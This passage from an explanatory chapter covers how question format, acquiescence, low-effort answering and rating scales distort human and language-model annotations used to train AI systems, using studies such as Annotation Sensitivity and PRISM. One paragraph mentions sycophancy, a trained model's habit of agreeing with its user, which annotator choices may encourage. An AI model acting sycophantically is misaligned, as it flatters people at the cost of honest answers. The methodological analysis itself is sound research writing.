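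On the better panel, education made no difference. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom probably invented their postgraduate degrees, produced the odd result, though excluding people who failed attention checks did not fully remove it. This supports the low-effort explanation, at least for online surveys, where there is no interviewer to be polite to. The same questions, asked in the same month, also gave values of *a* that differed by more than a factor of two between panels, which matters for AI developers because many of them recruit annotators online.

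### Remedies and their limits

The oldest remedy is balance, which means wording half the statements in one direction and half in the other. Someone who agrees with everything then gets a middling overall score, the same as a person with moderate views. Averaging the two versions of a single question has a similar weakness. It turns the 46 and 64 percent in the earlier example into an estimate of 41 percent, which is close to the truth, but it gives an estimate of 6.8 percent for a view that only 2 percent hold. Solving for *a* first avoids this error if the statements are true opposites.

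Designers can also drop the statement and ask directly about the underlying dimension. Saris and colleagues call such questions item-specific, because the answer options suit the particular question. For example, a researcher can ask people to rate their health from excellent to bad, instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. This saves respondents a step, because someone who reads "I am usually happy" has to work out how often they are happy and then translate that into a degree of agreement.

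The translation also loses information. A person who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or so constantly happy that "generally" seems too weak. A designer who treats every "disagree" as unhappiness will misread some answers. Likewise, people could reject "An assistant should usually give its own opinion" because they want it never to do so or always to do so.

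Saris and colleagues compared the formats in experiments within the European Social Survey, a set of interviews with random samples in many countries. Respondents answered questions on the same topics in different formats, so the researchers could separate differences in opinion from random error and from habits tied to the format. The item-specific questions gave much better data. The Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales* reports that this held in most of the countries, and that adding points to the agree–disagree scale did not help.

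The designer of an item-specific question has to know which dimension matters. "How often should an assistant give its own opinion?" is a poor question for someone whose answer depends on the evidence.

Another remedy is forced choice, where the designer shows both statements and asks which is closer to the respondent's view, so neither answer counts as agreeing. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, used forced choice for items on misinformation in 2020, and Cruz and colleagues prefer it in most cases. But like any short list of answers, it doesn't let respondents express a conditional view.

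### Where AI developers use these formats

Votes on principles show most clearly how people who agree with everything can distort results. The public-input exercise behind Collective Constitutional AI asked people to vote on statements about how an AI should behave. Suppose a developer adopts every principle that more than half of voters approve, and 10 percent of voters approve everything. Among the other voters, 45 percent support a principle and 55 percent support its opposite. The principle then gets 50.5 percent approval and its opposite gets 59.5 percent, so both pass and the model's written rules contradict each other.

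Ratings of supplied criteria, such as the rubric items in CoVal, are open to the same bias toward agreeing if people treat a criterion as a proposal to approve. Safety labels are also open to it when an annotator answers "Is this reply harmful?" with yes or no. The survey estimates may not hold for these tasks, because annotators see many similar items and often have written definitions to apply. A developer could measure the bias by asking a random half of the annotators "Is this reply harmless?" instead and checking whether the two "yes" rates add up to more than 100 percent.

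Pairwise comparisons largely avoid the problem because neither reply is the "agree" option, but other habits can still affect them. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that people tend to prefer options near the top of a list in written surveys. Annotators may similarly favour whichever reply comes first.

The formula for acquiescence also applies here. If 60 percent of annotators prefer the balanced reply about basic income, and a tenth always choose the first reply they see, the balanced reply wins 64 percent of comparisons when it comes first and 54 percent when it comes second. Showing the replies in random order gives 59 percent overall. Random order removes the advantage of the first position but not the noise, so the score difference that the reward model learns falls from about 0.41 to 0.36.

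Acquiescence, which distorts the answers people give, is different from sycophancy, a trained language model's habit of agreeing with its user. Annotators may encourage sycophancy by choosing replies that match their opinions, but those choices would reflect a real preference and could occur even if nobody acquiesced.

### Five versions of one labelling task

*Annotation Sensitivity* measured how the format of a labelling task affected both the labels and the models trained on them. In November and December 2022, the researchers had 917 Americans label 3,000 English-language tweets from an existing collection. The annotators, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. A tweet could contain both. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each person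 to one of five versions of the task, and each person labelled up to 50 tweets. Every tweet received three sets of labels in each version.

| Version | Task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One screen per tweet, with options for hate speech, offensive language or neither; annotators could select both labels | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
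| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Version A, the tick-box version, produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The researchers suspect that it is also the most common version in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest that the rates were low because some annotators may have ticked hate speech, the first option on the screen, and moved on without considering the second. Seeing the two labels together may also have made people focus on the difference between them and treat them as alternatives.

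Acquiescence could produce the same gap, since the other versions asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label. A blank tick box is also ambiguous, because the annotator may have rejected the label or never considered it, whereas a separate question requires an answer. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The researchers regretted not including a sixth version with the tick boxes in the opposite order.

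Annotators also found more hate speech when they looked for it first, whether they switched between questions for every tweet (29.6 against 28.2 percent) or went through all the tweets twice (33.5 against 31.8 percent). For offensive language, order made a clear difference only when they went through the tweets twice. Fatigue might explain this, because on the second pass they were rereading the same 50 tweets.

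The researchers then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each version. They used BERT, an older and much smaller language model than those behind today's chatbots, and repeated the training ten times for each version. They trained each classifier on 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750, against the combined labels from all five versions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on tweets with and without the label. For offensive language, the classifier trained on tick-box labels scored 77.2 percent, and the other four scored between 79.2 and 80.2 percent. For hate speech, the five classifiers scored between 68.1 and 70.4 percent.

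These differences in accuracy are small, but the classifiers also disagreed about individual tweets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the four classifiers trained on separate questions agreed with each other about offensive language at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the tick-box classifier at only 0.68 to 0.75. The tick-box format is a likelier cause of this gap than the difference in labellers. Different people labelled the tweets in each version, which could cause some disagreement, but the other four classifiers agreed closely despite this. For hate speech, agreement ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 and no version stood out.

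Tick boxes may not always lower the rates. *Annotation Sensitivity* summarises an earlier experiment, by some of the same researchers, that found the opposite. Annotators labelled 40.0 percent of tweets offensive when both labels were on one screen, but 35.4 or 33.8 percent, depending on the order, when the labels were on separate screens. There is good evidence that format changes the labels, but the direction of the change seems to depend on details of the task.

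The researchers could not say which version was best. They recommended using several versions within one dataset, so that the quirks of a single format do not shape both the training data and the test.

### When a language model gives the answers

Developers now often have language models apply such labels. The wording of a question still affects a model's answers, even though a model has no interviewer to please and does not get bored. In 2023 Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, on five known human response effects, including acquiescence and the order of options. None matched the human pattern on all five. Typing errors, which do not sway people's survey answers, significantly changed the models' answers.

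Braun examined acquiescence more closely by asking five models from 2024 and early 2025 about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in several forms. The neutral form offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Others asked for a yes or no answer to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" A consistent model that chose "valid" in the neutral form would say yes to the first two and no to the last.

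In English, rephrasing the neutral question as a yes-or-no question increased answers against the first option by 31 to 203 percent. With one exception, the models also answered "no" to the "disagree" question more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral form. Braun concludes that the models are biased towards the word "no", regardless of what "no" means in the question. The wording also changed the answers in German and Polish, but in no clear direction.

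The English counts also fit another interpretation. The table converts them into the share of answers that favoured the first option, such as "valid", regardless of which word the model used.

| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it…?" | "Do you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
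| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

In the last column, favouring the first option means saying "no". If the models simply tended to say "no", the figures there should be higher than in the neutral column, but they are lower for all five models. The models moved away from the first option under every wording. They may tend to reject whatever statement the question contains, which would be the reverse of acquiescence. Or the neutral question may have inflated the first option's figures because that option came first. Neither explanation resembles the human tendency to agree, so a correction that works for people would probably make these models' labels worse.

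Forced choice also affects how models answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, its answers ranked some countries above others. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The ranking may reveal a slight leaning that the midpoint hides, but a developer who used only the four-point scale would have recorded a preference that GPT-4o did not express when a neutral option was available.

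In the largest test of labelling formats for models, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (September 2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues gave seven models the 3,000 tweets from the human experiment. They varied whether the model gave the two labels separately or together, and in which order; whether it saw one tweet at a time or six; and whether it also had to state its confidence. Each model went through each of the 12 resulting designs three times.

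When a model repeated the same design, its labels hardly changed. The median agreement was 0.91, again on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was 0.76 between different designs and 0.54 with the majority of the human annotators. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent.

Reiter and colleagues call the variation that comes from the choice of model and design "instrument uncertainty". For 3,000 tweets, a conventional margin of error, which covers only sampling error, is about 1.5 percentage points either way for offensive language. Including the variation between runs, designs and models makes the margin 12.8 points for offensive language and 17.7 points for hate speech. Labelling more tweets with the same model and design would reduce only the sampling error.

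No single adjustment would correct the labels, because the models responded differently. Showing six tweets at once made three models find more hate speech and four find less. Asking the models for their confidence also raised the average share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Their stated confidence predicted whether a model would repeat its own label better than it predicted whether people would agree with that label.

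GPT-5.4 was the most consistent of the seven models. Its usual label changed from one design to another for about 14 percent of tweets, compared with 20 to 38 percent for five of the other models and more than 70 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. More capable models may therefore be less sensitive to format, but one model is weak evidence, and the study did not include Claude or Gemini.

The human experiment never asked for confidence. When the designs that did are left out, the models' results still varied between designs 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' average by up to 2.7 points.

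This contrast may come partly from the task. People could leave a box unticked, but the models had to write yes or no for each label. The models also differed from one another. When hate speech came first, as on the human tick-box screen, the share of tweets GPT-5.4 labelled offensive was 2.2 points lower than when it gave the labels separately. People's labels shifted in the same direction. A developer who has tested a labelling question on human annotators still has to test it on the model that will do the labelling.

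## Effort, and answers with no opinion behind them

People may agree with a statement regardless of its content because they are putting little effort into answering. In 1991 Jon Krosnick proposed that low effort also explains several other survey habits. Going through the four steps of answering is tiring over a long questionnaire, so many people satisfice, settling for a good-enough answer.

Some people go through all the steps of answering a question carelessly, stopping at the first few considerations that come to mind. Others skip recall and judgment altogether and look for an answer that will seem reasonable. Krosnick expected both to be more common when a question is hard, when the person is less able to think such questions through, and when motivation is low, for instance because the topic means little to them or they have already answered fifty other questions.

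People who answer carelessly tend to agree with statements or choose the first acceptable option on a list. Those who skip the thinking may give every item in a list the same rating, endorse keeping things as they are, say "don't know", or pick at random. A single such answer doesn't prove carelessness, since some people really do feel the same about every item. The evidence is stronger when these answers become more frequent towards the end of a questionnaire.

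An annotator who compares long replies faces all three of Krosnick's conditions. The task is difficult because they must keep one reply in mind while reading the other. Ability matters if judging the replies means checking a claim about tax law or a piece of code. Motivation is likely to be low because the question came from someone else and may be the hundredth that day. At 240 words a minute, reading two 300-word replies takes two and a half minutes, which allows 24 comparisons an hour with no time to check anything. An annotator paid per comparison can double their pay by skimming.

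An annotator who is skimming might choose the first reply that seems adequate, or judge by visible features such as length, headings and a confident tone. If asked to score a reply separately for accuracy, helpfulness and safety, they might give it a four on each. These shortcuts are worse for training than random mistakes because a reward model can learn them. They also work against unusual views, which usually take more effort to express. An annotator who is content with either reply only has to click, but one who dislikes both has to write a comment or describe a better reply.

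### The time cost of an open answer

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ProCompNav*, compared how long people take to answer closed and open questions. They were designing a robot that finds objects in a home and has to ask which of several cabinets the user means. Twenty volunteers looked at a picture of an object and answered the robot's questions about it, in one condition by pressing "yes", "no" or "unknown" and in the other by typing an answer. The median answer took 2.69 seconds with the buttons and 9.25 seconds with typing. All 20 volunteers were faster with the buttons and preferred them.

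Of the 540 open answers that users typed, 481 (89.1 percent) had at most three words, and the median was one word. Language models standing in for users in the same project wrote roughly 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer to similar questions. A developer who tests an open question on simulated respondents would therefore expect far more text than people are likely to write.

The study is a weak guide to questions about values. The participants were unpaid South Koreans in their twenties and thirties, recruited through the researchers' colleagues and acquaintances. Korean attaches grammatical endings to words, so three Korean words can express more than three English ones. The questions were about things visible in the picture, such as a colour, so one word was a complete answer. Participants may also have preferred buttons partly because they each answered 27 open questions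 and only 13 with buttons.

Answer times also depend on the setting. In a second study by the same team, participants could do other work while they waited for the robot's questions. With the same kind of buttons, the median answer took 5.28 seconds when the questions came in a batch and 6.27 seconds when they were spread out, about twice as long as in the first study.

Another seven seconds would hardly matter to an annotator who has just read for two and a half minutes, but explaining a view takes longer. Typing 30 words at 40 words a minute would add 45 seconds, or 30 percent of the reading time. An open question therefore adds proportionally less time after a long reply than after a short one, although a tired annotator may still skip it.

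### Answers without opinions

Someone can also try hard to answer and find they have no opinion to report. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied Americans who answered the same political questions at two-year intervals. Their earlier and later answers correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect stability and 0 no relation.

Converse found two reasons to doubt that people had simply changed their minds. The overall percentages hardly moved, so nearly everyone who switched one way would have needed to be matched by someone who switched the other way. And answers four years apart were typically as closely correlated as answers two years apart. If opinions had been drifting steadily, a correlation of 0.4 after two years should have fallen to about 0.16 after four.

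Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and were answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and well-informed people do it too when a question is new to them.

The simplest version of this theory divides people into those with a fixed opinion and those who in effect flip a coin. If a share *q* has a fixed opinion on a question with two answers, the proportion who give the same answer twice is

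q + (1 − q)/2

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued instead that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind when asked. Preferences formed this way are called constructed preferences. On this account, someone who says yes in March and no in June has reasons for both answers, and the answer changed because the question, the news or the previous item brought different reasons to mind.

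The two explanations can fit the same data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, people who repeated their comparisons favoured the same reply 68 percent of the time. If we treat each answer as a choice between A and B, the coin-flip theory gives a *q* of 36 percent, because 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. But if everyone leans towards one reply and chooses it 80 percent of the time, the chance of the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 0.68.

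Asking a third time doesn't help tell the two theories apart, because both predict that 52 percent of people will give the same answer all three times. Their predictions first differ the fourth time, when the coin-flip theory predicts 44 percent and the other predicts 41 percent. Measuring that gap reliably would take thousands of people.

Developers should treat coin-flip answers and weak preferences differently. Coin flips contain no information and only dilute the rest of the data, but a reward model can recover a weak preference, such as an 80 percent leaning, from enough comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and consider it defensible to train on the choices of someone who prefers A in 75 percent of contexts. They object to training on answers with no preference behind them and on variation caused by the wording or the order of presentation.

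### "No opinion" and tie buttons

The obvious remedy is to let people say they have no opinion. Adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers. If the people who choose it would otherwise have answered at random, the remaining answers become more reliable.

However, Krosnick also lists answering "don't know" as a way to save effort. He and several colleagues later tested the option in nine survey experiments. People chose it most often late in the questionnaire, and those who put little effort into their answers chose it more than others did. Leaving it out did not make answers less stable over time, so offering it had probably kept some people from giving real opinions.

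Ghafouri and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to offer an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, track how often annotators use it, and not penalise them for it. This advice makes more sense for annotation than for an ordinary survey, because a developer who sees many "unsure" answers to one item can rewrite the item or the instructions, while a pollster usually has only one chance to ask.

Answering "I don't know" may also do less harm than guessing. In tests with simulated users, Kwon and colleagues' robot reached the right object in 23.7 percent of attempts. Its success rate fell to 21.2 percent when a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", and to 17.1 percent when a fifth were wrong. But someone guessing between yes and no is wrong only half the time, so guessing on a fifth of the questions would make about a tenth of the answers wrong. With that many wrong answers, the robot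 succeeded in 19.9 percent of attempts. This is 1.3 points lower than with the "I don't know" answers, a gap no larger than the usual variation between runs. The robot also had to ask more questions when users said they didn't know, and its questions had correct answers, unlike questions about values.

In a preference dataset, the equivalent of a "no opinion" option is a tie button. Suppose 100 annotators compare a balanced reply about basic income with a partisan one. Forty prefer the balanced reply, 10 prefer the partisan one, and 50 have no view. Without a tie button, those 50 have to choose. If they choose at random, the balanced reply wins 65 to 35, and the best-fitting difference between the two replies' scores is 0.62. A hundred people with firm opinions who split 65 to 35 would produce the same data.

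With a tie button, the developer sees 40 votes, 10 votes and 50 ties, and must decide what to do with the ties. Dropping them leaves 40 to 10 and raises the difference to 1.39, so the model learns a strong preference even though half the annotators had none. Counting each tie as half a vote for each reply brings the difference back to 0.62. The better choice depends on whether the 50 could not judge or thought the replies equally good. Either way, the developer at least knows that half the annotators did not choose.

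Random choice is also the least harmful outcome without the button. Suppose 70 percent of the undecided annotators choose the longer reply, and the partisan reply is longer. The balanced reply then wins by only 55 to 45, and the difference shrinks to 0.20. On a prompt where nobody has a view, such as a greeting, the longer reply wins by 70 to 30, for a difference of 0.85. If this happens across many prompts, the reward model learns to score longer replies higher, and training lengthens replies to every kind of question.

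A tie can mean that both replies are good, that both are bad, that the annotator cannot tell, or that the annotator wants to move on. A "both bad" button separates out the second meaning and gives an annotator who wanted a religious reply but received two secular ones a way to object. The reward model cannot use this objection directly, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores. A developer could instead write new replies for the prompts with many "both bad" votes, but someone would still have to ask the annotators what was missing.

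### Sorting annotations into four types

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether people's answers are preferences before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four types of answer, and the table gives an example of each from PRISM, where people rated replies from 1 to 100. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same reply from the same model.

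| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Cases found | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment that depends on which considerations come to mind | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
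| Measurement artifact | A misreading or a fault in the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

To find unstable answers, they used a computer to measure how similar prompts were, then paired similar ones that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful requests to an AI were, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

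The order reverses when Ghafouri and colleagues calculate a rate for each annotator and take the median, which is 56.4 percent in PRISM and 36.7 percent in PluriHarms. They suggest that PRISM's ratings varied more because an overall score for a reply covers more qualities than a harm rating does. That does not explain why PRISM's median is nearly three times the rate for all its pairs.

The likely reason is that the two PRISM figures come from different sets of pairs. In a robustness check in the appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, close to the median. That set has about 31 pairs per participant. PRISM participants rated up to four replies to each opening message, and four replies make six pairs, so five conversations would yield 30. The larger set may consist mostly of different replies to the same message, which people have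 good reason to score differently. If so, the 56.4 percent figure is weak evidence about whether their preferences are stable.

Different replies also account for much of the smaller set. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies, and only 44 of those also involved the same model. The table shows these 44 cases.

These repetitions were unplanned and occurred when participants happened to send the same message more than once, which is more likely with "Hello" than with a question about insurrection. Greetings, thanks and similar messages made up 18 of the 44 cases, and only four concerned values. The finding that 57 percent of the cases were non-attitudes is therefore weak evidence about value-laden questions, which concern Ghafouri and colleagues most. They also looked only at inconsistent answers, so, as they acknowledge, the cases cannot be used to estimate how common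 each type is overall.

The classification depended on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues usually counted a case as a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference behind it, so it was almost inevitable that all 18 generic exchanges would be classified that way. They concede that others might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data.

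The greeting's scores may reflect a real preference about which greeting was best, because the participant probably saw it alongside other models' replies to the same "Hello". A plain greeting might score 10 next to three warmer ones and 100 next to three poor ones, in which case the scores would have changed because the other replies did.

### Unstable harm ratings

The PluriHarms analysis has many more ratings, but they all come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, they thought one prompt was clearly worse, for example because it asked how to gain the trust of younger children.

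On the equivalent pairs, 16.7 percent of the annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. On the four unequal pairs, 7.9 percent of annotators rated the milder prompt as more harmful by more than 15 points.

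These figures are more informative than the 35.7 percent, which counts every large difference as an inconsistency. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs, the annotator rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, which the detailed analysis treats as correct. If we count only differences of more than 15 points between equivalent prompts, or in the wrong direction between unequal ones, the total falls to 113 of 673 pairs, or 16.8 percent.

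A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The two reactor prompts may not have been. Their average harm ratings were 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that annotators as a group saw a difference. The pair about reverse-engineering software is probably the paper's best evidence that individual ratings are unstable. The averages were almost the same, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2 percent of annotators gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart.

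The third equivalent pair asked about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Both averages were 6.2, and only 5 percent of annotators differed by more than 30 points. People may well be surer about harmless questions, but scores near the end of a scale also have little room to vary. The same problem affects the paper's broader claim about harm.

### Strict raters, permissive raters and filtering

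Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether less consistent annotators differ in what they consider harmful. Since PluriHarms has no repeated items, they measured consistency across different prompts in four steps:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
2. For each annotator and theme, they calculated the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they are spread.
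3. They calculated the variance expected if they grouped the same person's scores at random.
4. They divided the first variance by the second to get an "inconsistency ratio". A ratio near 1 means that someone's scores vary as much within a theme as in a random group.

Annotators with ratios below the median rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. Across annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators make the results more permissive, so their errors do not cancel out.

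That conclusion depends on treating a wide spread of scores within a theme as a fault. Suppose two people each rate five prompts about violence and five harmless ones, and both would give the same scores again next month. Both score the harmless prompts 0. One gives every violent prompt 100, and the other gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to how dangerous they are. The first person's ratio for violence is 0 and the second's is about 0.7, while the first person's average harm rating is higher, at 50 against 30. This reproduces the reported pattern, although both people are consistent. Dividing by each person's overall variance does not remove the effect, because someone who gives whole themes the top score has no spread within those themes but a lot between themes.

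The researchers then simulated small annotation projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking the majority's view on whether it was harmful. A score above 50 counted as harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority label on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

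They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the label for 18.6 percent of prompts, but this figure seems to be the sum of the two results. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 28 flipped labels would be 18.7 percent and 17 would be 11.3 percent. Some labels would probably flip with any smaller group of annotators, so a comparison with random halves would show how much of the change is due to consistency.

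If the ratio partly measures how finely people distinguish between prompts, a developer who filters by it will remove sincere people with a more permissive view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio among 97 annotators, so the filter would probably not exclude any one demographic group. But given the gap of 13 points, it would still exclude one side of a disagreement about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict thresholds can discard valid answers, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering this way produces a better reward model.

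They also reject the suggestion that annotators were just not paying attention, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. Others might say that a more elaborate statistical model could absorb the noise. They answer that such a model would still treat a missing preference and a context-dependent one as different amounts of the same noise, although only the context-dependent one contains information. They cite the permissive tilt against the view that errors average out over many ratings, but this is the part of their evidence most open to doubt. They agree that it is still unknown how common the problem is in other datasets and how it affects trained models.

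Developers could settle much of this cheaply by having annotators rate some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that having five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating would cost $5,000, and that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that annotators do not just remember their earlier answer. Repeats would still not show whether annotators interpret a criterion such as "helpful" the same way.

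Exact repeats are also fairer to unusual views than the inconsistency ratio. An annotator who always prefers a religious reply will choose it again. Someone who wants neutrality unless the evidence is overwhelming may score neutral replies very differently across prompts, but should give the same score when shown the same prompt and reply again.

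## Ratings, rankings and pairwise choices

Every response format leaves out part of an annotator's judgment, even when the annotator judges consistently. Suppose an annotator reads four replies to one prompt. Scoring each from 1 to 10 shows how much they liked every reply, including whether they thought any of them was good. Ranking the four shows which reply they preferred in each of the six possible pairs but not by how much, and four terrible replies can produce the same ranking as four excellent ones. Choosing between two replies shows only which of those two they preferred.

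According to Lambert, developers who train on comparisons often keep ratings only as extra information about the data, even though ratings seem to be the most informative format. One of the good reasons to be wary of ratings is that people tend to use little of the scale.

### Scores that bunch together

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a one-day workshop on how online platforms choose what to show their users. The 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Several said that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. When users are asked whether a post was "worth your time", most posts qualify, so the answers barely separate the somewhat worthwhile from the very worthwhile.

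YouTube has used a scale that runs "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This puts more options where most answers fall, but leaves viewers who disliked a video with only one. A developer looking for harmful replies would need most of the options at the negative end.

The workshop reported practitioners' experience, not an experiment, but annotators of chatbot replies have shown the same habit. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), which compared the two formats, found that about 80 percent of replies scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Human annotators gave a large share of them a perfect 7.

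Survey researchers met this problem when they tried to measure values, because most people think that honesty, responsibility and good manners are all desirable. Their usual answer was to have people rank the values. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey of American adults, describes a procedure that the sociologist Melvin Kohn used with parents:

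1. The interviewer shows the parent a list of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and an interest in how and why things happen.
2. The parent picks the three most desirable, then the most desirable of those.
3. The parent picks the three least important, then the least important of those.
4. The researcher scores the qualities from 5 for the most valued to 1 for the least, with 3 for the seven that the parent did not pick.

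In the experiment, some randomly chosen respondents followed this procedure, while others rated each quality from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Alwin and Krosnick concluded in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985) that the two methods put the values in a similar order for the sample as a whole. But the pattern of which values went together differed between the methods.

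Arithmetic explains part of the difference. Under Kohn's procedure, every parent's scores add up to 39, so a parent who scores obedience higher has to score something else lower. If all 13 qualities vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/12, or about −0.08, whatever parents believe. Ratings push the correlations upward. Some people rate nearly everything extremely important and others give lower ratings overall, which makes all the qualities appear to rise and fall together.

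Kohn found that parents' rankings varied along a dimension from obedience to self-direction. Rankings make such a result more likely, because they require a parent who wants two qualities to put one above the other. Ratings let the parent call both extremely important, but do not show which should take priority when they conflict. Likewise, if a developer asks people whether an assistant should be honest and kind, most will rate both highly, and the developer will still not know what the assistant should tell someone who has written a bad poem.

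In survey research, the form-resistant correlation hypothesis is the assumption that relationships between answers stay the same when the question format changes. Krosnick and Alwin note in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* that research on parents' values had cast doubt on it, since ratings and rankings gave different correlations.

Neither rating nor ranking is clearly better. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reviews earlier studies in which rankings were slightly more stable over time but ratings were somewhat better at predicting other things about a person. Later, *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) presented evidence that ratings are more valid. Ranking also takes about three times as long as rating, by one estimate, and people who find it tiring may not make the fine distinctions it requires. One compromise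 is to have people pick the most and least important items before they rate anything, which spreads their scores out more than rating alone.

### When a choice and a score disagree

The same person can also give opposite answers in two formats. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between gambles with about the same average payoff. One gamble might offer a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the other a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Participants also put a price on each gamble separately. Many chose the gamble they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize.

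This is called a preference reversal. The opposite pattern, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the likely win, was rare. Careless answers alone would not easily produce such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting too little for the odds, but give the odds more weight when they choose. If so, each format leads people to weigh the same facts differently, rather than measuring one hidden preference with a different amount of error.

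Bansal and colleagues describe a similar case with chatbot replies. Annotators who compared two replies preferred one because it was dense with content and found the other dull. In the ratings, the dense reply lost marks for its density and for not following the instructions, while the dull one received an average score.

To see how often this happens, they collected ratings and comparisons of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. They turned the ratings into choices, so that a reply rated 5 counted as preferred to one rated 4, and equal ratings counted as a tie. Annotators making comparisons could also call the replies equal. In the paper's detailed results, the two formats gave different results for 59.4 percent of the 500 pairs judged by people and 58 percent of the pairs judged by the model GPT-3.5. The paper's introduction swaps these two percentages.

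Most of these disagreements were mild. The two formats produced opposite preferences in only 14.2 percent of pairs. In the other disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ratings tied in 40.8 percent of pairs and comparisons in 30.9 percent, as one would expect if scores bunch together.

Ordinary differences between annotators could account for much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues separately compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Agreement between the ratings and the comparisons, scored the same way, is 63.1 percent. Changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator, so the headline figure is weak evidence that people reversed their own preferences as the gamblers did.

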